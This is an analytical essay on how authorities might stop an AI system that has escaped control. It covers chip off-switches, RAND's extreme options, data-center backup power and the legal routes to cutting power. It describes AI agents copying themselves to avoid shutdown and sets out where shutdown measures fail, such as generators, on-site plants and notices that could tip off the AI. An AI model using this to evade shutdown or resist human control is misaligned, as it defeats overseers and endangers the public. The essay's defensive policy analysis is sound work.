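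Remote off-switches would give a few chip-producing states, at present mainly the United States, power over equipment that everyone else depends on. This objection is the hardest to answer, because American officials have already accepted its premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveyed 20 possible controls in April 2026, concludes that the principal objection to disabling chips remotely is "political, not technical". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates often cite as a model, works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their nuclear plants.

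According to the same survey, remote disabling still needs research and development, and its political prospects are "speculative", the lowest of the survey's four grades. Better engineering would do little to improve those prospects and could worsen them, because a more reliable switch would give its holder more leverage.

Lost sales would hurt Nvidia and also weaken the switch, because if buyers moved to chips without one, it would reach a smaller share of the world's AI computing. The survey cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up chip development in the rival country. Castro made a similar point in 2024, writing that China was already turning to its own suppliers.

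The H20 affair only partly supports the trust argument. It shows that a government can use the mere proposal of a switch as a reason to discourage purchases. But if China was turning to its own suppliers more than a year before the summons, Beijing may have wanted companies to avoid the H20 anyway. Some buyers in China also evidently still want Nvidia's chips. At the December hearing, Huang conceded that computers containing them are being smuggled into the country, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Demand might be weaker if the chips had a known switch.

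### Who should hold the keys?

Even if no hacker could take over a built-in off-switch, someone would still control it. Nvidia compares this to buying a car when "the dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake" in case it decides you shouldn't be driving.

In Castro's account of the Center for a New American Security's proposal, data center operators who refused to report how they used their chips could be unable to renew their licenses. A control meant for smuggled chips would then also force lawful owners to disclose what they were computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that established AI companies could use central control against competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it. These fears are reasonable. US officials stretched export law to restrict Anthropic's models in June, and would presumably be tempted to find new uses for a chip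 switch too.

Several proposals would therefore divide the keys among governments. A chip would need signatures from all of them, or from a majority, before it could start a large training run or renew its license. This resembles the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither a thief with one key nor a single government could authorize the run or the renewal alone.

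Whether dividing the keys among governments prevents abuse depends on what the signatures are for. If every government must sign to renew a license, any one of them can shut down all the chips by refusing, so dividing the keys increases the number of governments that can abuse them. If the signatures are instead needed to stop the chips, any one government can block an emergency halt, including the government whose own company built the dangerous system.

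A majority rule avoids both vetoes and copes better with ordinary delays. Suppose five governments each independently answer renewal requests on time 95% of the time. All five would answer on time in only 77% of cases, but at least three would do so in 99.9%. In political disputes, however, their answers are not independent, because governments tend to side with their allies. A country that expected to be outvoted would have little more reason to trust the group than to trust Washington.

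Nobody has built such a system for AI chips. The survey rates shared control of training runs as speculative and lists basic open questions, such as who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one did not respond. Dividing the keys would also not protect against a flaw in the chips, which an attacker might exploit without any key.

A simpler solution is to give the switch only to the chip's owner. Nvidia does not object to this if the feature is optional software, like remote wipe on a phone. An owner-only switch largely addresses the fear of foreign control, and a thief who stole one owner's key could stop only that owner's machines. But it helps little when the owner refuses to act or has lost control of the computers that relay the order. A data center operator who does want to stop the machines can already cut their power.

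### The cost to lawful users

Castro's remaining objection is that the wrong people would pay. Chipmakers would pay to add the controls, computing would become more expensive everywhere, and customers would get nothing they wanted. China already had a stock of chips without switches. Expiring licenses and divided keys would not remove this problem, because they would still require special hardware and an organization to run it. An optional switch would cost unwilling buyers less, but determined adversaries would not use it.

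Evading off-switches may be harder than it sounds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models by linking computers on different continents at ordinary internet speeds, which leaves no central site for a regulator to switch off. The largest of these models had about 10 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many, so the method was still a long way from producing a model of that size. Governments could lower the thresholds for control to catch smaller systems, but according to the survey, this would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business work.

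Nvidia's alternative is to vet its customers more carefully. By July 2026 it had reportedly cut its list of authorized buyers in Asia and sent inspectors to check on them (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). This puts more of the burden on sellers and suspicious buyers without adding a weakness to the chips. It has not been enough, however, and Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone.

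Vetting customers would also do little about a loss of control, because that could begin at a reputable company. Castro was responding to proposals to enforce export controls, and Nvidia to proposals to prevent misuse. Neither compared the danger of a switch with the danger of an AI system that nobody could stop, so their arguments do not show which is greater.

The claim that adversaries will use chips without switches also applies differently to an escaped AI system. A hostile government can plan for years and buy or make such chips. An escaped system would probably start on its developer's hardware, where a law could have required a switch, and could spread first to other lawful users' machines. Some harm to those users would then be unavoidable. But the system could also look for older or foreign chips that had no switch.

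## The view that physical measures fail once an AI system has spread

Some people doubt that pressing a built-in off-switch would help, because the AI system might by then be running in too many places. Advocates and opponents of these switches mostly argue about whether anyone should have one. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) concludes that in the worst cases people could "probably not" simply turn off an AI that went wrong. Companies already serve their models from several data centers at once, and a system trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it had access to.

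RAND's Michael Vermeer makes the most careful version of this argument. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved. Although he doubts these remedies, his opinion piece *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) argues that causing human extinction "wouldn't be that easy" for an AI.

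### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers only the most extreme emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and officials have already concluded that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice to counter it worldwide.

Those conditions rule out most physical measures at the start. Vermeer excludes cutting power to data centers and isolating parts of a network because these measures are local. In a footnote, he also excludes military strikes on power or computing sites and high-power microwave attacks, which he thinks would be hard to carry out globally. That leaves a nuclear pulse (HEMP), a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools.

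For each option, Vermeer lists the conditions it would need to work. A HEMP attack would have to disable enough electronics, harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to respond, and not provoke other nuclear powers into striking back. If the AI recovered from backups or survived in shielded robots, the attack would have crippled the computers, communications and power supplies that people needed to fight it. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions would hold. He also thinks an internet shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective.

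He is a little more hopeful about the AI tools. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the system and remove them. Its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue system might have to hijack machines to run on. But to win, the hunter might need almost as much independence as its target, and people could then lose control of it too. Both ideas are still speculative.

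The options would also interfere with one another. A hunter AI needs working computers and a network to reach its target, so it would be much less useful after a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) or an internet shutdown. Vermeer's suggested order therefore makes sense, with AI tools used first, then an internet shutdown, and HEMP as the last resort. He warns that even all three might not be enough.

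He concludes that the existing technical tools may not be able to stop an AI that has spread globally. He also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, so that many of them can act quickly at home and nobody has to rely on one country's drastic action. If no good response exists, he writes, "it will be imperative that we never encounter such a crisis".

The paper is a strong argument against relying on desperate global measures but a weaker one against physical shutdown in general. Vermeer excluded local measures because their reach is limited; he did not find that they would fail. He says that if authorities could identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a pulse. His call for early planning also overlaps considerably with the case for building off-switches now. The remaining disagreement is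 largely about how long local measures stay useful, which depends on how quickly people work out what is happening.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND had already explored that problem in a role-playing exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of these officials, and another had only one.

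In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer-controlled machinery around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

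The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess might start a confrontation with the country whose help it needed.

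Players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, so officials would not have to identify the attacker first. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In every run, however, the players questioned whether the government could stop robots and other computer-controlled machinery on a wide scale, and they did not know which machines were most vulnerable. They would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including foreign companies. Some players thought the off-switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software. In two runs, players raised concerns about how such switches would affect security and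 civil rights.

The exercise cannot show how likely an AI is to spread this far, because the designers wrote the spread into the scenario. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in their scenario the agents were already everywhere. The delay in identifying the attacker is more realistic, since it lasted a week in the exercise and OpenAI took longer than that to recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face incident.

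### Matching the order to the incident

Even when officials know that an AI system is responsible for an incident, they have to decide what to switch off. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advise that the order should match the incident's source with the least disruptive measure and its owner. The owner may not be the company that developed the AI, and could be hard to reach at night.

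Choosing a response can be fairly simple when a criminal misuses a commercial model, because the developer might only have to cut off the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures and more coordination among the people who control them.

Shutting down an AI system becomes much harder as it spreads. Suppose it is running at 100 sites, and at each site officials have a 95% chance of tracing it, reaching the right person and shutting it down in time. If the outcomes are independent, officials have less than a 1% chance of stopping the system at all 100 sites, though on average they will stop it at 95. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the remaining five copies can do, how much hardware they need and how quickly they can find more.

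### How much hardware a copy needs

A strong model that anyone can download still fits on very little hardware. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights in early November 2026. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and the same size, so one server with eight high-memory chips should still be enough to run a copy. Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, ran the original K3 for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days. A moderately successful criminal group could afford that.

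K3.1 Pro is also close to the best closed models on some tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers tend to publicize their better results, however. The gap is wider in hacking, the skill a system would need most if it spread by breaking into servers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities.

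Companies generally don't publish the size of their closed models, so an exact comparison is impossible. But if a frontier model were four times as large as K3.1 Pro and its memory needs grew in proportion, it would need about 32 of the same chips, or four servers, which is still a tiny amount of hardware for a data center. Secrecy protects a closed model from copying much better than size does, because nobody can run a copy until the weights leave the developer's control.

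Many other organizations own suitable hardware. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 12 to 16 million H100s, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of that computing power. If all three companies had switched off all their chips, at least 70% of the worldwide total would have kept running. Even on the lower estimate, that is equivalent to 8.4 million H100s, enough to run more than 260,000 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips per copy. This number of copies is an upper limit, since the owners were using most of those chips for other work.

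The need for AI servers limits where a strong model can run undetected. Martindale (2026) notes in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that K3 needs "serious hardware" to run at scale. Its weights take up nearly 50 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a top gaming card, so an ordinary home computer is poorly suited to running it. AI servers are expensive, and their owners have good reason to notice if someone else is using them. Weaker models can run on home computers, but officials might not need to find every copy of a weak model to contain the danger.

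A system would need more than hardware to spread. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found warning signs in advanced AI models of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

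### What a partial shutdown could achieve

A shutdown that misses some copies could still give officials more time. In the example with 100 sites, the five surviving copies would have to double a little more than four times to reach 100 again. That would take about a month if each doubling took a week, but only about four hours if each took an hour.

Officials could also repeat the shutdown. If each round removed 95% of the copies, the total would shrink as long as the copies doubled no more than four times between rounds. Assuming 95% for every round is optimistic, because the copies that survived the first round would probably be the best hidden. But officials would have learned something about how the system spreads, and server owners could fix the weaknesses it was using.

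Shutting down large data centers could also make the surviving copies less dangerous, even if it did not end the incident. A few servers can run a model, but they can't train a much stronger successor or support thousands of agents at once.

Vermeer similarly distinguishes containment from eradication. A successful internet shutdown could stop a system from spreading or coordinating its copies, but people would then have to organize its removal from the machines it already occupied without using the internet. A partial shutdown is useful only if people can use the time it gains.

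Gaining time through a shutdown may help little if it comes late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found that companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A partial shutdown looks quite promising against a few hundred copies of a system on rented servers, but much less so against the agents in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, which were already taking over factories.

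### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much foreign control over their computers people should accept. But the case for building off-switches early, the case against building them into chips, and the doubts about stopping a system that has spread also depend on factual questions:

- How quickly could an AI system spread, compared with the time people need to detect it, trace it and act?
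- How long can a data center keep running after it loses grid power?
- Would a nuclear electromagnetic pulse disable the computers running the AI, or mainly damage the infrastructure people need to recover?
- Can a distant authority reliably tell what a chip is and where it is?
- Can a chip be made to stop on command without giving an attacker the power to stop it too?
- Can robots and vehicles be stopped safely through their own controls, and can microwave weapons or jamming stop those that don't respond?
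- How often do devices built for emergency shutdown or self-destruction fail when people need them, or operate when they shouldn't?

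## Does cutting grid power stop a data center?

A large data center that loses its grid connection will probably keep computing for hours, because it has batteries and generators for outages. This backup power would also keep it running if a utility disconnected the site to stop a dangerous AI system.

Cutting grid power is also the last resort, and it is not much use against a system that can copy itself during the day the shutdown takes to work.

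### From batteries to generators

Data centers rely on uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the computers to a battery as soon as the incoming voltage drops too far. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes these devices in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025. Some sites use units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others put a unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in every server rack.

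The batteries only need to cover brief disturbances or, in a full outage, the time it takes to start a generator, usually minutes at most. The generator then supplies the building. Another design replaces the battery with a heavy flywheel, which keeps electricity flowing while a diesel engine starts.

When the grid recovers, a site with batteries normally goes back to grid power almost at once, while staff usually have to reconnect a flywheel system by hand. Some data centers also count grid disturbances, and after several in quick succession they move to backup power and stay there until someone switches them back.

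After that, the site depends on fuel and cooling. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site whose cooling fails may have to shut down long before its fuel runs out. Generators normally power the cooling, but NERC notes that cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage disturbances.

Fuel is a much bigger problem for a giant site than for a small one. Diesel generators burn very roughly a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt site would need about 6 million liters a day, or 200 large tanker trucks, while a 5-megawatt site would need one truck. Officials could probably keep 200 trucks a day away from a giant site, and the fuel companies would notice the orders. But the rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' example runs on rented capacity in a colocation center, which might need only a few deliveries.

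An operator could also make the fuel last longer by turning off most of the servers. A strong model needs so few servers that a site could shut down nearly all of them and still run the system officials were worried about.

Not every data center will have full backup power. An owner might buy less of it for training models than for serving customers, because an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved state, while customers notice immediately when a service stops. If so, cutting grid power would be more effective at stopping the development of a new model than at stopping one already in use.

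### Three accidental tests in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest groups of data centers, and three times since 2024 many of them have disconnected from the grid at about the same moment. These unplanned events tested backup power on a larger scale than any drill is likely to.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a transmission line. As designed, the line's protection system isolated the fault and made several attempts to restore service, each causing another brief dip in voltage. About 1,500 megawatts of load dropped off the grid. NERC found that all of it was data centers and that the utility had disconnected none of it. The data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power.

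Most of the load, about 1,260 megawatts, stayed off the grid for hours, largely because the systems that count disturbances wait for someone to reconnect the site. A very large amount of computing equipment can therefore run without the grid for hours. It apparently returned to the grid when staff chose to reconnect it, and there were no reports of sites running short of fuel.

Something similar happened on February 17, 2025, again with about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States.

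The largest event came at 7:56 on the morning of July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a transmission line out of service. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the lost load at about 3,800 megawatts, the most PJM has ever experienced. The data centers disconnected from the grid in two waves, the second in response to the high voltage caused by the first. They were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

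For the people inside, this was a success. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes a typical handover to backup power. A switch operates, the batteries take over, a generator gets the signal to start, and "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after their grid connection "was severed". That isn't quite what happened in Virginia. Dominion Energy, the local utility, never cut the data centers off in 2024, and it says that in the 2026 event the sites switched to backup power while the grid was still supplying electricity.

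These events are very good evidence that batteries and generators work at many sites at once, because the equipment does much the same thing whether the grid supply is poor or has gone completely. They are weak evidence of how long a site could last, because every operator could return to the grid before running low on fuel. The measurements were also of power drawn from the grid, so they would not show whether a few servers failed inside a building.

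#### How large was the July 2026 event?

PJM's total doesn't match the two waves that Dominion reported. Dominion counted 2,970 megawatts in the first wave and 1,099 in the second, for a total of 4,069. Load across PJM's whole territory fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. In Dominion's zone it fell by 3,869, from 17,448 to 13,579.

The most likely explanation is that the smaller figures are net losses. The net loss would be smaller than the sum of the waves if some data centers returned to the grid before others left, or if other customers used more electricity during those two minutes.

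The recorded times also don't match. PJM had recorded its full drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's log. Meters that report at different intervals could cause this gap. The August presentation by PJM and Dominion does not reconcile the figures, and Dominion calls its findings preliminary. About 3,800 megawatts is a fair figure for the net loss, and about 4,100 megawatts for all the load that left the grid at some point.

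### The danger to other customers

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large load disconnects, the surplus energy makes the generators spin slightly faster, and the frequency of the grid rises above its normal 60 hertz, or cycles per second. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
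|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time to restore balance | About 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Return of the data centers | Most after several hours | Within 30 minutes |

The two recovery times measure slightly different things. In 2024, the frequency settled after about four minutes. In 2026, PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within its permitted limit, and the standard allows 30 minutes.

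Neither event came close to a blackout. NERC says the frequency in 2024 never rose enough to cause concern. Voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that normally supports it. In 2026, PJM quickly told power plants to produce less.

But PJM warns that spikes in voltage and frequency can damage grid equipment or set off further disturbances. The second wave in July 2026 was a small chain reaction of this kind. According to POWER Magazine, a power plant already running at its minimum output can't reduce it further when a load disappears. If enough plants are in that position, operators may have to shut some down, and they might need them again when the data centers come back. A sudden return can also cause trouble, because generators have to make up the shortfall.

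These risks don't rule out disconnecting one dangerous site. Even the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking would draw roughly 1,250 to 1,450 megawatts at peak, including cooling and other overhead. That is less than the load the grid lost without warning in July 2024.

Disconnecting a whole region's data centers would be far riskier. Wharton's presentation includes an estimate by Dominion that data centers account for 27% of its previous record load, or about 6,800 megawatts, nearly twice the July 2026 loss. Grid operators could make such a shutdown much safer by spreading it out and reducing generation as they went. But they would need notice, and a message to dozens of utilities, power plants and data centers might also warn the AI system, particularly if it had access to any of their computers.

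### Rules for staying connected

The Virginia events have led grid authorities to write new rules for data centers. Many of these rules concern *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the July event that the data centers "are disconnecting too early".

On July 16, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, gave NERC until December 31 to submit standards for "computational loads" (FERC, 2026). The industry uses this term for facilities that include AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Data centers had not been subject to NERC's standards before.

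NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards would apply to sites that use 50 megawatts or more and connect to the grid at high voltage (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Based on the titles NERC (2026) announced in August, the three new standards cover studies and data before a site connects, operational data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment. NERC has left minimum ride-through requirements to a later phase, which it expects to complete in 2027.

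PJM wants to move sooner. Egan and Choi's *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (2026) set out a draft in September that PJM planned to file in November. A data center would have to keep drawing its usual power through small dips in voltage. It could reduce its use during deeper dips, but would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The accompanying *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (PJM, 2026) would require an existing site to comply if its owner expanded it to 50 megawatts or more after November 1. PJM put projects already under study or contract in a separate transitional category.

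PJM's wider November filing deals with connecting new sites. PJM would study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Texas already has a ride-through rule, which took effect on August 1, 2026. It generally exempts data centers that were operating, or had approval to connect, by mid-November 2025. The exemption is understandable because, as Savalia says in POWER Magazine, some existing sites cannot ride through disturbances and some of the design changes would take years. But it may also let many of the sites most likely to leave the grid suddenly keep doing so for a long time.

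Ride-through rules would barely affect a deliberate shutdown, because they concern disturbances that last seconds and a data center could still use its generators in a real outage. NERC's other standards could be more useful. If owners of large sites have to register and share operating data with the grid, officials can more easily learn which company runs a building and whom to call. That would fill part of the gap in US data that Sattler complained about. But a 49-megawatt site could run many copies of a strong model without having to register.

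### Power plants on the site

Unlike backup power, which is for emergencies, *on-site generation* supplies a data center in normal operation, with or without a grid connection. Cutting grid power to such a site may remove very little of its electricity, or none.

In an order summarized by Mondaq, FERC gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt plant that uses 900 megawatts to serve a customer on the same site and 100 megawatts to serve the grid. If that customer were a data center and the utility cut the connection, the utility would lose 100 megawatts of supply, but the data center could still get its full 900 megawatts, provided the plant could run without the grid to keep it stable. Not every plant can, but an owner who has paid for a private plant to avoid outages has a strong reason to choose one that can.

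Government policy is encouraging such plants. According to Energy Central's *Trump's energy moves rattle electric utilities*, the White House wants AI data centers to generate their own electricity, mainly to relieve the grid and reduce costs. Utilities object that this could make the grid less stable and raise customers' rates. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* describes PJM's August 2026 plan, which also encourages them because large users without enough new generating capacity behind them could lose some of their supply during shortages.

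These may be sensible energy policies, but each new private plant makes a power cutoff less reliable as a last resort. An order to stop a data center with its own plant would have to reach the plant's operators or fuel suppliers as well as the utility. Governments that want to keep the option of a power cutoff should settle who those people are, and what authority they would answer to, before approving the plant. Adding this condition to a permit takes little effort, while negotiating it during an emergency could take days.

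### Emergency powers over electricity

The US government can already have data centers taken off the grid in some emergencies, but so far only with the expectation that they will keep running. In January 2026, during a large storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began issuing orders that let grid operators switch data centers to their backup generators to free electricity for everyone else.

In July the department extended the idea to a heat wave, authorizing the grid operator PJM to have data centers switch to backup generators. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that PJM never used this authority, although the title *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) suggests that East Coast data centers had to switch. SPP, another grid operator with the same permission, hadn't used it either, according to Spotlight PA. When demand in PJM's territory reached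 a record in early July, PJM warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but then found that it didn't need them to.

Later that month, data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts left PJM's grid within two minutes without being asked, so moving to backup power is evidently easy. For a shutdown, these orders are almost the opposite of what officials would need, because they take a data center off the grid but leave the AI running.

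The department's main emergency power over the grid is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that the section authorizes the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission equipment during a war or another emergency. The article calls the department's use of the section for the Campbell power plant unprecedented, because state and federal regulators had already decided that customers did not need the plant. An administration might therefore try to stretch the law again to disconnect a data center. But the section is about connecting equipment, so this would be a long stretch, and the owner would have a good argument in court.

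A Texas law deals more directly with disconnection. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, generally covers users of 75 megawatts or more that connect to the main Texas grid after the end of that year. Before connecting one, the utility must make sure it can reduce that customer's supply during a shortage so severe that it is already cutting power to other customers. This is useful because it puts working equipment in place and makes clear who operates it.

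However, the law applies only during an electricity shortage, so it would not cover a rogue AI system when power is plentiful, however dangerous the system was. Legislators could fairly easily add a second condition, since the equipment would be the same, but they would still have to deal with the data center's backup generators.

### Switching off from inside the building

A data center's operator is best placed to overcome backup power, because it can stop the generators, disconnect the batteries and switch off the servers in whatever order does the least damage. Many sites also have an emergency power-off control for fires and electrical accidents, which cuts the supply to the computers themselves so that the backup power can't take over.

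Such a control works in seconds, but it may stop everything in a room, including other customers' work. An accidental press causes the kind of outage that the batteries and generators are there to prevent, so operators have good reason to keep the control away from passers-by. If they lost control of an AI system, they would usually do better to find the servers running it and turn off only those.

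Stopping a strong AI system may also be hard because, as Axios points out, it runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". An operator who switched off one room might leave the system running in another room, or in a building owned by someone else. Companies are responding with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they need.

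Destroying the site would also disable its backup power, and it would not require the owner's consent. But it would endanger people, wreck equipment used by hospitals, banks and other customers, and destroy logs that investigators might need to find other copies of the system. The service might also simply move to the company's other data centers. Officials would need extraordinary evidence before attacking a data center. They would have to show that the system was there, that it was nowhere else, and that nobody could reach the switches inside. If they had that evidence, they could probably also get someone into the building.

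### Who could give the order?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut an AI system's power both quickly and lawfully. They call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

They consider a mid-range case, in which a moderately dangerous system, short of a civilizational emergency, runs on identifiable hardware and cannot quickly move elsewhere. These conditions are fairly favorable to a power cutoff, which makes their pessimism more convincing.

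The main legal problem is speed. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules weren't written for an industrial site that must be disconnected urgently, or for a building whose computers could, without human direction, harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order under existing law, but the AI could copy itself to another site while they waited.

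Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if private companies won't act voluntarily, but they identify five ways a court order could fail. These include difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Solving one of these problems would not be enough. Even if a judge signed an order within minutes and the utility complied immediately, the backup generators would still start.

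They also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. H.R. 9917, for example, leaves out a building's power supply.

The criticism is fair, but new powers over utilities might not add much. An operator that is willing to help can switch off the servers itself. Cutting grid power would be most useful against an operator that refuses, but that operator can keep the data center running on its generators.

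Cutting grid power is more useful in cases between these two, such as when nobody can reach the operator, or when the staff have lost control of their own computers but can still get to the generators. It would limit how long the site could run and put pressure on a reluctant owner, who would have to pay for diesel and explain the situation to other customers. A giant site without its own power plant might be able to run for only a fairly short time, while a colocation center of a few megawatts could run for days.

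A law on emergency shutdown should probably apply first to the data center's operator and cover every source of power on the site. An order that named only the grid connection would leave out backup power, which matters most in the first few hours. Officials would also need the authority to enter the building, because the operator could otherwise refuse them entry and keep running until the fuel ran out.

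### A drill that would settle the question

Most of the remaining uncertainty is practical, and a few well-designed drills could remove a lot of it. A data center operator would volunteer a working site and move its customers' work elsewhere. Engineers would leave a harmless test program running in place of the rogue system, set up to move between sites automatically as a commercial AI service can. The utility would notify the grid operator and then disconnect the site.

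Observers would record when the batteries took over, when the generators started, and how quickly the site used its fuel. A day's measurements would give a good estimate of how long the fuel would last, so the test wouldn't need to run until the tanks were empty. Observers would also check whether the test program had appeared at another data center, because that result would do the most to undermine a power cutoff.

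The drill should then be repeated in two versions. In one, staff would help as soon as the order arrived. In the other, they would do nothing, and officials would have to stop the backup power using only the information and legal authority they really had. The difference in how long the two shutdowns took would show how much a shutdown depends on cooperation. The sites should include a small colocation center, because it is closer to the case that Colgan and colleagues consider and because the largest companies are likely to have the best procedures.

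If an uncooperative data center stopped within an hour of losing grid power, calling the power cut a "weak backstop" would be too harsh. If it were still running the next day, governments would do better to focus on the operators' own controls and on legal access to the building.

The legal part can be tested without a data center. Government lawyers could take a mock application to a retired judge, have a utility's lawyers respond, and time the process from the first phone call to an order the utility would accept. Officials should do this first because it would cost very little, and if it took three days, they would know the order was too slow before anyone had tested a generator.

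## Would a nuclear electromagnetic pulse stop AI hardware?

A nuclear explosion high above the ground could damage computers over a wide area, but it would probably damage the power grid more than servers inside a solid building. That makes a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) a poor way to shut down AI, because people need the grid at least as much as an AI system does. It is very uncertain how much of the grid or the servers would survive, and experts have argued for decades about the grid alone.

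### Three pulses in one

HEMP has three parts, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3.

E1 comes first and lasts about a millionth of a second. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains how it forms. Gamma rays from the explosion strike air molecules in the upper atmosphere and knock electrons loose. Earth's magnetic field makes these electrons turn together, and, like the current in a transmitting antenna, they send a burst of radio energy toward the ground. The burst reaches everything between the explosion and the horizon. People below would feel no blast and receive no nuclear radiation.

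Engineers usually assume that E1 peaks at 50,000 volts per meter. A field that strong can put about 5,000 volts across a wire 10 centimeters long, while computer circuits run on a few volts. But most places would get much less than the peak. In one example from Savage and colleagues, the average field across the exposed region was about a tenth of the maximum.

E2 resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike. In *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, Horton (2019) puts E2 at one five-hundredth of E1's strength and expects it to do no harm to the transmission system, which already has lightning protection.

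E3 is slow and weak, but it can badly damage a power grid. The explosion distorts Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines. Solar storms do the same. According to Horton (2020), E3 can be much stronger than a severe solar storm but lasts only a few minutes, while a storm can last for days.

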